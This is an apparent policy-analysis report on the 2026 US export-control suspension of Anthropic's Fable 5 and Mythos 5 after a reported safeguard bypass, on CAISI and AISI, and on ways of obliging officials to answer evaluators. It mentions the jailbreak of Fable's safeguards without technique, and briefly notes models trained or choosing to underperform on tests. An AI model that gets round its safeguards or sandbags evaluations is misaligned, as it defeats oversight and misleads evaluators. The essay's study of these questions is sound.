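On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

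Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the American government, AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to bypass Fable's safeguards before its release. None found a universal jailbreak. The statement does not name the American agency involved. CEPA, a think tank, also says both governments reviewed the model.

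The government had no settled procedure for a release like this. The June order was a week old, and the review it called for was not due until August. Several unnamed sources told Fox Business that officials had nevertheless made clear to Anthropic that Fable would be the first test of the order. The article, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, gives the administration's side at length.

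*The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) and *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) give the most detailed accounts of what followed. Both rely heavily on unnamed sources, so the table shows where each item comes from.

| Time (US Eastern) | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June | On a scheduled White House call about another subject, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentions that his researchers have found a way round Fable's safeguards. Officials suggest that he tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and he does so the same day. | Two people familiar with Amazon, quoted by Nolan |
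| Thursday evening to Friday morning | Amazon and at least five other companies call senior officials. | Unnamed sources, Axios |
| Early Friday 12 June | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. | An official, Axios |
| Friday, 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat. | A source at Anthropic, Axios |
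| Friday, 5.21 pm | Anthropic receives an export control directive. | Anthropic |
| Friday, about 10 pm | Users lose access. | Axios |

The directive was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The requirement also applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

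Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little obvious reason to damage the company. It has not confirmed the calls, saying only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details. S&P Global reports that Kessler, a Commerce Department official, would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role when Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about him at a congressional hearing. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. If so, Jassy's call was closer to a consultation than to lobbying.

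Jassy also reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, but the government's directive covered only Anthropic's.

#### Two accounts of the same Friday

Sacks gave the administration's version on X on Saturday. According to Reuters, he wrote that officials had imposed the controls "reluctantly" after Amodei "refused" to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces the opening of his post, where he says he believes his account is true after talking to people inside and outside government, so the account is partly secondhand.

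| Question | Anthropic, or people close to it | Sacks, or administration officials |
|---|---|---|
| Had the government accepted the release? | Yes. It had advance notice and gave explicit approval. | Officials had set expectations that Anthropic then failed to meet. |
| How much warning did Anthropic get? | 90 minutes, with no details of the threat | Hours of talks before the deadline |
| How serious was the bypass? | Minor. It exposed known flaws that other public models can also find. | Serious. It opened up the hacking abilities of Mythos. |
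| How did Anthropic respond? | It never refused to fix anything. | Amodei refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. |

The two sides may be describing some of the same events differently. On Friday, Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow, and the model stayed up past the 90-minute deadline. An official could fairly call that a refusal to withdraw the model, while Anthropic could say it was still willing to fix whatever the government showed it. Other points are harder to reconcile. An official told Fox Business that Anthropic had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to the company replied that there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The Wall Street Journal's sources described nearly 24 hours of persuasion, but Anthropic's side says the 1 pm call came without warning. Call logs would show which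 account of the timing is right.

The disagreement about the bypass is more important, because anyone with Amazon's report and access to the models could have tested it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the report included one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability, and that every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same thing. It lists eight, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and much weaker models of Anthropic's own. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Both judgements come from Anthropic or from somebody it chose.

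The result would have affected the decision a great deal. Under the threshold rule, an official should act when p, the chance of serious harm, exceeds C ÷ L, the cost of acting over the loss. If withdrawing the model removes only a share r of the risk, because people can get the same help elsewhere, the rule becomes:

p > C ÷ (r × L)

Suppose again that serious harm is 20 times as bad as the withdrawal. If the bypass gave users something that only Mythos could offer, r would be close to 1 and a 5 per cent chance of harm would justify the directive. If other models could do nine-tenths of the same damage, r would be 0.1 and the chance of harm would have to be 50 per cent. Sacks and Amodei could therefore have reached opposite conclusions by disagreeing only about r.

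The administration also had reasons not to wait. On Friday nobody could rule out a wider bypass, and Anthropic had itself said publicly how dangerous Mythos was. Semafor's sources said officials also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access, though it is unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic says nobody raised this during the talks about the bypass. A voluntary pause over the weekend would have done little harm compared with a large cyberattack, and would have given CAISI time to test the claim. But a 90-minute deadline left no time for a test, and by Friday evening the government had given Anthropic only spoken evidence.

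#### CAISI's part, and the return of the models

CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, are both part of the Commerce Department. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes CAISI as "only peripherally involved" in the decision, which it attributes to a struggle for influence among people close to the president.

CAISI became more involved after the models went offline. On Monday 15 June, Anthropic's senior technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department. An unnamed person told WIRED that CAISI and Cairncross's office took part in the talks, and that Lutnick joined by phone from the G7 summit in France. According to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026), Tom Brown, a co-founder of the company, and Sarah Heck, its head of external affairs, led the talks for Anthropic.

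The company then trained a new safety classifier. Anthropic says that it stops the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The public cannot check this against CAISI's findings, because officials had told CAISI to stop publishing. If Anthropic's summary is accurate, the government's evaluators thought well of the safeguards in place on 12 June. This suggests that the same test a fortnight earlier might have led to a smaller response, though it does not prove the directive wrong, because strong safeguards can still have a hole in them.

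On 26 June Lutnick allowed a limited group of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The next day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Pentagon and the NSA still had to approve Fable 5, although other agencies had already judged it safe. On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the following day. Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Four weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order that expressly avoided requiring government approval.

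The controls applied to foreigners, yet Fable returned to users around the world once the safeguard and Anthropic's relationship with the government had changed. The nationality rule seems to have served mainly to force the company to negotiate. A couple of weeks before the release, the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls in a dispute about foreign access to Mythos, so officials already had this power in mind when Amazon called.

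Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests, all of which could help evaluators. It began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The proposed scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody could turn it into an attack, and how hard it is to find. If such a scale had existed in June, Bessent could have asked Jassy to rate the jailbreak on each of these four factors and had CAISI check the ratings.

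The export control on Anthropic also affected other developers. The Information had reported, citing an American official, that the administration was unlikely to impose similar restrictions on other companies. Within two weeks, however, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners it had approved. OpenAI objected that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Sacks had predicted in May that a voluntary review would work like a compulsory one. By the end of June, companies did have reason to fear releasing a model without the White House's agreement, but the reason was the use of export controls, which Sacks defended.

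### The accord, the Security Council and China

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at a lunch with technology executives. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) draws on Semafor and Politico, whose unnamed sources credit Zuckerberg with the idea and the draft. The idea came out of a conversation the week before with Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, who sat next to Zuckerberg at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and sent a draft to other executives before the lunch. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

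The one-page accord calls for four layers of safety controls from developers but sets no deadline or penalties. Representatives of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Companies know which controls they can put in place quickly, and rival executives are more likely to sign an agreement they wrote themselves. But companies also have an interest in keeping their own obligations light. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was only a start. The accounts of how it came about credit executives and officials and do not link it to any particular evaluation.

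Six days before the lunch, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei had briefed the UN Security Council, according to the Associated Press. Such briefings can help governments that have no testing body of their own, but those governments are also the least able to check what they hear. Both speakers had commercial interests in how governments regulate AI.

On 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. It is unclear who the envoys were or whether evaluators took part. Evaluators could contribute a lot to an incident channel, because the two countries would have to agree on what counts as an incident and how to tell a model's misbehaviour from a deliberate attack. Seismologists in Geneva faced a similar problem in 1958, when they discussed how to tell underground nuclear tests from earthquakes.

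### Conditions that favour direct dealing

Several conditions might make leaders more likely to rely on direct contact with developers. A few episodes, mostly from one administration, are not enough to show how much each condition matters, but they fit some explanations better than others.

Speed helps explain all three American decisions. Trump dropped the May order within hours of Sacks's call, Lutnick sent his directive about a day after Jassy's call, and the accord was signed less than two weeks after the dinner. Evaluators are usually slower, so a leader who wants an answer the same day will tend to get it from someone on the phone. But only the Fable case had a plausible emergency. The deadline in May was a ceremony the White House had scheduled itself, so officials could have spent another week on the disputed points before inviting anyone.

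Developers' greater knowledge mattered most in the Fable case, because Amazon's researchers found the bypass within two days of the release. Finding it first didn't mean Amazon knew the most about it, however. Amazon could show what its researchers had got Fable to do, but the government still needed to know whether that was unusual. In May, the companies knew best how a review would affect their own schedules, but they had no special insight into the danger to banks or hospitals.

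The government acted against Fable, a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, which suggests that dependence on a developer's products does not protect the developer. When the model went offline, automated work stopped halfway through, and companies hurried to switch to rival models, some of them Chinese. The administration was worried about Chinese competition, so the switch to Chinese models may have encouraged it to end the dispute, though no official has said so. Dependence on AI in general fits the May decision better, since Trump justified that decision by AI's importance to the whole economy.

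Personal trust affects whom leaders listen to. Sacks could call the president, and Jassy could reach the treasury secretary within hours. Anthropic had taken part in pre-release testing and still could not persuade officials on the day. Axios's *They screwed us* (2026) quotes one source who said that the company and the administration seemed to "speak in different languages". Another suggested that if perfect safeguards were impossible, a change of attitude might be enough to resolve the dispute. Evaluations don't measure attitude, and a friendlier company's model could have had the same weakness. Personal contact also helped end the dispute. Axios's sources credited Lutnick and Bessent with calming it, and an administration source said that Anthropic had worked well with the government by then.

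Rivalry between officials gives developers more people to approach. The May draft would have given the Treasury a leading role, although CISA and NIST usually handle such reviews. The Brennan Center argues that the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead the government's response to AI. It also points out that Commerce, which had only a consultative role in the new testing process, a few days later claimed broad powers over access to models. According to Gizmodo, the Wall Street Journal saw the June order as a victory for Bessent and Cairncross. Several departments could therefore claim to be in charge when Amazon and the other companies called. There is no proof that any official acted to outdo another, but nobody had clear responsibility for sending the report to evaluators first.

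Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the hardest condition to assess. The company had refused to let the military use its models for "any lawful purpose", and in March Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, moved to designate it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. Sacks and a White House official denied that the dispute was connected to the Fable directive. But Nolan reports that it had made Trump's technology advisers more hostile to the company, and CEPA sees a pattern of the administration increasing pressure each time Anthropic declines a request.

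The government also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon, so fear of powerful hacking tools probably explains some of what happened to Fable. But the government made a request to OpenAI before release, while it gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline and then a legal order. Anthropic's quarrel may have influenced how harshly officials acted, even if it didn't cause them to act. The difference may also have arisen because Fable was already public, which made the matter more urgent, and because OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that resisted.

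### The case for taking the call

Developers are often the first to learn of a problem, and sometimes only they can. They see how a model behaves in training, which AISI and CAISI do not, and they hold the records of incidents such as OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal. In that case a phone call to a minister would have been far better than an email to a public inbox. A government that insisted on hearing everything through its testing body would get some warnings later and others not at all. Competitors and business partners may also report, as Amazon did, weaknesses that a developer would rather play down.

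Developers are also entitled to a view on rules that affect them. The companies that wanted a period shorter than 90 days may have been right, and the order Trump eventually signed moved closer to what they wanted. Evaluators cannot tell a president how a rule will affect investment or whether companies will cooperate with it.

None of this requires the leader to decide during the call. Bessent could have thanked Jassy, passed the report to CAISI that night, and asked Anthropic for a short pause while CAISI tested whether the bypass gave access to abilities unique to Mythos and whether other public models could do the same. Even a rough answer by Sunday would have been better evidence than either company's opinion. If Anthropic had refused to pause, the government would have had a stronger argument for the directive. Officials might reasonably have restricted the model at once if the report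 had shown an attack in progress, but Anthropic says it had not received evidence of any harmful result.

### Where the comparison with diplomacy fails

Personal impressions matter less, and technical facts matter more, when a government deals with a company under its authority than when it deals with a foreign leader. Nixon could not order the Soviet Union to scrap a submarine, so he needed its leaders to agree. Meeting a foreign leader in person can be valuable because it may show whether the leader wants a deal and will keep it. An American developer has to obey American law whether or not its chief executive is sincere. The Commerce Department, for example, made Anthropic withdraw two models in less than five hours.

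Unlike diplomats dealing with another country, the government could use legislation to compel developers to share information. American inspectors could enter Soviet missile bases only after Gorbachev agreed to let them in. Congress could require developers to hand over models, logs and incident reports for testing, but it has not done so. Such a law could make officials less dependent on friendly executives for information.

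The law protects developers as well. Anthropic can challenge the government in court, as it did over the Pentagon's designation, and can publish its objections. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the directive raised questions about whether the government can use export controls to regulate access to a model. A president may treat two foreign powers differently for strategic reasons, but companies can reasonably expect the same rules as their competitors and an explanation when the government restricts them. Lutnick's letter contained none. Anthropic also complained that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

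Developers can influence their own government in ways that foreign leaders cannot. They lobby, supply federal agencies and employ American voters, and their executives sit beside congressional leaders at state dinners. Independent findings are therefore more useful to a leader, who will hear the companies' side anyway.

The comparison with diplomacy works better for governments with less legal power over the companies. Britain can regulate what a developer sells to British customers, but it would struggle to make a Californian company hand over an unreleased model. When Andy Burnham phoned Amodei in November, he was in some ways acting more like a diplomat than a regulator. Britain also could not control what the US government did to the company. AISI had helped test Fable 5 before its release, but British users still lost access to it that Friday along with everyone else.

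## Who controls the testing bodies, and what obliges officials to answer them

AISI and CAISI depend on their governments for leaders, money and permission to publish, and on developers for models to test. During 2026 the White House changed who ran CAISI, what it could publish and whom its staff answered to. The White House also reportedly asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI for a time. There is no public evidence that these actions changed any test result, but they affected who learned the results and how soon.

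### CAISI's leaders and publications

In April, four days after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director, the White House asked him to resign. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials acted after realising he had worked at Anthropic. A government could reasonably worry about a conflict of interest in evaluations of Anthropic's models, though Burns could have recused himself from those. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once worked at OpenAI and still held his post in July, according to Transformer, so having worked for a developer did not automatically disqualify someone.

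Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that a Commerce Department official indicated the appointment had been temporary from the start. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, cited press reports that the White House had ousted both men. The evidence for this is much stronger for Burns than for Fall. After Fall resigned, Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting director of CAISI, and he still held both jobs in November.

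CAISI therefore had a temporary head, or none of its own, during most of the year's disputes about models. Fall reportedly briefed officials, or was briefed himself, on what Fable 5 could do, and his office seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. Transformer concludes that these tests had little influence, and points out that nobody in the federal government is legally required to listen to CAISI.

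CAISI continued to publish some work after the June instruction to stop public reports, so Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) overstates the effect when it says that the centre has stopped publishing its research. CAISI (2026) completed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on 8 July and published its key findings. It judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to an American model from the previous December, and similar in hacking ability to one from February. Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the safeguards of another Chinese model did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In October, CAISI helped to publish the practices for handling incidents with AI agents.

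Both July assessments were of Chinese models. Members of Congress could read CAISI's view of GLM-5.2 but not its view of Fable 5, which the government had just taken off the market. Critics had feared this kind of selection after the 2025 DeepSeek report, although the GLM-5.2 assessment was hardly propaganda. In it, CAISI called the model probably the most capable that anyone could download at the time of its release. Khanna complained of a different gap, writing that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which Trump's own AI Action Plan had directed it to study.

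Some Republicans objected too. In a letter released on 26 June, Senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported a larger role for the NSA, but argued that published findings help companies and outside researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

The White House also told CAISI to take down its May announcement that it would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Hindustan Times. The announcement contained no results, so the instruction can't be explained by a need to keep attack methods from criminals, which can justify secrecy. Officials may have wanted to avoid committing the government while the June order was still in draft. Some officials also read the later halt to public reports as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations.

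Other plans also left out CAISI. A national security memo in June mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but not CAISI. In July the White House started Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, and named Commerce as a participant but not CAISI, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

### The unpublished framework

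In September, the White House had still not released its framework for voluntary model reviews, and CBS News reported that the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, had written to ask for it. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. But in November Cairncross's office declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

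Part of the framework probably has to stay secret, because developers who knew the exact test tasks could train a model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The procedure is less sensitive. On 3 August five Democratic senators asked who decides that a model is too risky, how a company can offer technical evidence or appeal, and how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk. That last distinction was at the centre of the Fable dispute. The senators requested an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), and a public answer would have given a hacker very little help.

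The senators worried mostly that customers who cannot predict when the US government will withdraw an American model may choose a Chinese one. The secrecy also makes it harder to use findings inside government, because a department that has never seen the rules cannot easily tell who should receive its evidence about a model, or how much evidence would be enough.

### Nearer to the president

Trump began calling AI "super intelligence" in September 2026, and CAISI's name changed to match. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), was using the new term by 30 September, and news agencies were using the centre's new name by 12 October. The renaming has no known effect on what CAISI tests.

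The change in reporting lines matters more. On 12 October The Information reported that the administration would move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays the report, which relies on unnamed officials. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions. A Commerce official said Lutnick had himself invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre. If so, Cairncross may already have been helping to run CAISI when he told it to stop publishing.

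Four weeks later, two former officials told the Associated Press about informal reporting to a White House office. This may be the same arrangement. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

Trump had announced his Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, eight days before The Information's report, and said that it would report directly to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its four named leaders include a senior Pentagon official and the head of the federal personnel office, but nobody from CAISI or the Commerce Department. Previously, a CAISI finding would have gone through the director of NIST to Lutnick. It might now go to Kratsios or Cairncross, then to Jay Clayton's force, and then to Wiles and Trump, though no public rule requires this route.

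Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter favours executive discretion and secrecy, and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The critics also fear that the White House could alter or mute findings. Rovner's theory of politicisation gives that fear some support, because Trump has publicly committed himself to rapid AI development and outsiders cannot repeat a secret test.

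Those who expect CAISI to gain influence and perhaps money can point out that it had little of either at Commerce. In Britain, AISI's influence depends partly on a similar closeness to the prime minister, whom its chief technology officer also advises. Even at Commerce, CAISI was never legally independent of the president, who can dismiss the commerce secretary at will, just as he can dismiss Kratsios and Cairncross.

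Both readings could be correct, with findings reaching the president more often and everyone else less often. The next restriction on a model will provide some evidence. If officials ask CAISI for a test before deciding, the move has given it influence. If a finding that contradicts the White House's position still reaches Congress unchanged, CAISI has also kept its independence. An informal reporting line makes both harder to check, because it may leave no record of who received a finding and what they did with it.

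The AI Security and Innovation Act, the bill that would raise CAISI's budget to $20 million, would also write the centre's role into law and order a study of moving it out of NIST. If it passed, a president would need Congress to abolish the centre, but could probably still choose a director who raises no objections.

### AISI's missing models

In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, saying that the model was available only to a set of organisations in the United States. When Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked about this in the Commons, Burnham spoke about AI's risks and benefits for national security. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* quotes the Cabinet Office's reply that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before. In a letter quoted in ANI's *Build machines that serve us*, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee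 that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI was in "daily conversation" with companies including Anthropic.

On 24 September Politico offered an explanation, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until an American review, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the request came from Cairncross's office and was meant to secure American systems before the models were shared with partners. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* carries a Bloomberg report in which a British official confirmed the story. The evidence for the request is therefore fairly good,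 although neither company confirmed it. It is less clear that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request, since no account says when it was made.

A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". AISI had tested both Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their release, which is consistent with the official's claim if American agencies saw each model first. The request may therefore have affected when AISI got a model more than whether it got one.

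It makes sense for the US to test a model first if the model can find unknown flaws in government networks. But delaying AISI's tests also has a downside for Americans, because AISI has found weaknesses in products they use. Transformer notes that the developers' published safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none by CAISI, though CAISI may have reported some in secret.

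On 12 October Kanishka Narayan announced that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He said ministers had worked for weeks with the American government and the developers to keep pre-release access. Gemini 4 Argon is Google's model, but Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan did not name the other models, so his announcement does not show that AISI had received Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express points out that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

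Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days is close to the time between Politico's report and Narayan's speech, so it may measure the time between two pieces of news. The gap in testing could have been shorter or longer. AISI had regained access to OpenAI's newest models by the time it published the Zero Energy result in December. Narayan was careful about the future, saying that a country that relies on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

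### Requests and duties

Members of Congress tried to get answers about CAISI by writing letters. Khanna set a deadline of 1 September, and the five senators asked for a reply within 30 days. No law obliges officials to meet such deadlines. When the House Science Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to Kratsios about a different programme in August, they acknowledged that as members of the minority they could not compel him to testify. A majority can issue subpoenas, but it seldom wants to embarrass a president of its own party.

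Some laws and official rules go further. They oblige an official to respond to a warning, or to take open responsibility for disregarding it.

#### The EU's qualified alerts

The EU's AI Act set up a scientific panel of experts to advise the AI Office. The European Commission appoints the experts, who must be independent of AI developers and may not take instructions from anyone in this work. Under Article 90, the panel may send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or that a model meets the Act's conditions for posing systemic risk, which would bring it under stricter duties.

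Only the panel can issue an alert, so AISI or an academic who found a dangerous capability would have to persuade its members to issue one. The alert must include a contact at the developer, a description of the facts and the panel's reasons.

The Commission may then use its powers of investigation:

1. It informs the AI Board, on which the member states sit.
2. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
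3. If the alert concerned a concrete risk, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code.
4. If the tests raise serious concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A developer that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers over companies are strong, but the duties on officials are weak. Under Article 90, the Commission "may" act on an alert. It must inform the Board before using its powers, but the article does not require it to explain a decision not to act. The Commission has separate rules for the panel's procedure, but they cannot oblige it to act on an alert.

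No qualified alert appears to be on the public record. The Act doesn't require anyone to publish one, so the lack of a public record is only weak evidence that the panel has issued none. Article 90 and most of the Commission's powers over these models began to apply only on 2 August 2026.

An alert can stay confidential, which reduces the risk of revealing a weakness to attackers but also makes the alert easier to ignore. If the Commission took no action, outsiders might never learn that the panel had warned it. Publishing the number of alerts each year, and how many led to an investigation, would reduce that problem without describing any model.

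#### Ninety days to reply

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents and recommends ways of preventing them. Like AISI, it cannot make rules, but federal law (49 U.S.C. § 1135) requires the transportation secretary to respond formally in writing to each recommendation within 90 days of receiving it. The secretary must say whether they intend to adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, and must include a timetable for any part they accept and detailed reasons for any part they refuse. The board makes both the recommendation and the response available to the public.

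The secretary can refuse the board's recommendations or miss a promised timetable. The board spent decades recommending automatic systems to stop trains before a collision, but Congress required them on many lines only in 2008, after a crash in Los Angeles killed 25 people. The duty to reply was not enough to produce a rule, but it left a record of the advice and the answers that legislators could use.

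A similar duty for AI would need changes, starting with a shorter deadline. The developer of Kimi K3 planned to let anyone download the model within 11 days of its release, so a reply after 90 days would come far too late to influence that plan. An urgent finding might need an answer within days, even if officials can state only who is responsible and what happens next. Secrecy is easier to deal with, because an official can send the full reply to a few cleared members of a congressional committee and publish a summary.

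Evaluators would also have to make recommendations for officials to answer. AISI's Trends Report contains none, so a minister could satisfy a duty to reply by simply acknowledging the report. The NTSB's recommendations name a recipient and a specific action, which makes a vague answer easier to recognise.

The last change concerns independence. Congress separated the NTSB from the Transportation Department in the 1970s because it thought investigators could not work properly inside an agency they might have to criticise. CAISI has no such separation. If its staff now report to Cairncross, he can stop or change their reports before they reach him, even if he is given a duty to answer their findings.

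British coroners have a comparable power. When an investigation reveals a risk of further deaths, the coroner must report it to whoever could reduce the risk, including government departments. The recipient has 56 days to say what action they will take and when, or explain why they will take none. There is no specific penalty for failing to reply. The power applies only after a death, so it could not help with a warning about a model that has not yet hurt anyone.

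#### A minister's written direction

In Britain the most senior official in each department, usually the permanent secretary, is its accounting officer and answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending. The Treasury's handbook *Managing Public Money* requires that spending be within the law and the department's authority, meet standards of public conduct, give value for money, and be feasible.

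If a minister wants to go ahead with a proposal that fails one of these, the accounting officer explains the problem in writing and asks for a formal direction. The minister can change the plan, drop it or sign the direction. Once the minister signs, the accounting officer must carry it out, and responsibility passes to the minister. The accounting officer sends the papers to the head of the National Audit Office, who normally passes them to the Commons Public Accounts Committee. The department also publishes the direction unless there is a good reason to keep it confidential.

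In April 2022 Matthew Rycroft, the permanent secretary at the Home Office, asked for a direction on the plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda. The plan's value for money depended on deterring people from crossing the Channel in small boats. He wrote that there was not enough evidence that it would, though he accepted that it might. The home secretary, Priti Patel, directed him to proceed, arguing that a lack of reliable modelling should not delay the policy. The public could see what Rycroft had said about the evidence and that Patel had decided to go ahead.

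This device gives democratic discretion more protection than the others, since the elected minister always has the final say. It can also be quick, as when ministers issued several directions for emergency loans and wage support in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. But it covers only spending, so it would miss many AI findings. If AISI warned that attackers could hijack an AI agent that a department planned to buy for its benefits system, the accounting officer might doubt that the purchase was feasible and ask for a direction. If AISI warned about a model already on sale and the minister did nothing, there would be no spending to question and so no direction to request. Officials may also hesitate to ask for a direction, because doing so makes a disagreement with their minister public.

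#### Thresholds agreed before a test

A government can also decide before a test what result would make it act. This makes it harder for officials to judge how serious a result is by whether they like it.

The AI Act contains a threshold of this kind, though it measures computing power instead of a test result. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic. A common estimate for language models is:

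training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A model with 300 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would therefore need about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. Neither side can easily dispute the arithmetic, but the number of operations is a weak guide to what a particular model can do.

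Other thresholds leave more to developers or to secret procedures. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define what levels of severe risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model they could not keep below those levels. Each company sets its own levels and judges whether it has reached them. Narayan's advice to developers in October, not to release a system if they "can't adequately control the risks", has the same weakness. The US government sets its own threshold for a "covered frontier model", but the threshold is classified, and the designation requires no restrictions on the model.

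A threshold based on a test also has to allow for chance. Suppose a minister agrees to delay any model that completes a simulated attack in at least 3 of 10 attempts. A model whose long-run success rate is 30 per cent would avoid the delay 38 per cent of the time. More attempts would make the rule more reliable for models whose success rates are not close to 30 per cent.

| Rule for delaying the model | Chance of a delay if the long-run success rate is 10% | Chance of a delay if it is 30% |
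|---|---|---|
| At least 3 successes in 10 attempts | 7% | 62% |
| At least 8 successes in 40 attempts | 4% | 94% |

These figures assume that the attempts are independent. In April, AISI used a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. At that limit, the second rule could require up to 4 billion tokens per model, which would be a bigger burden for CAISI than for AISI. The rule also wouldn't help if the model recognised the test and deliberately did badly.

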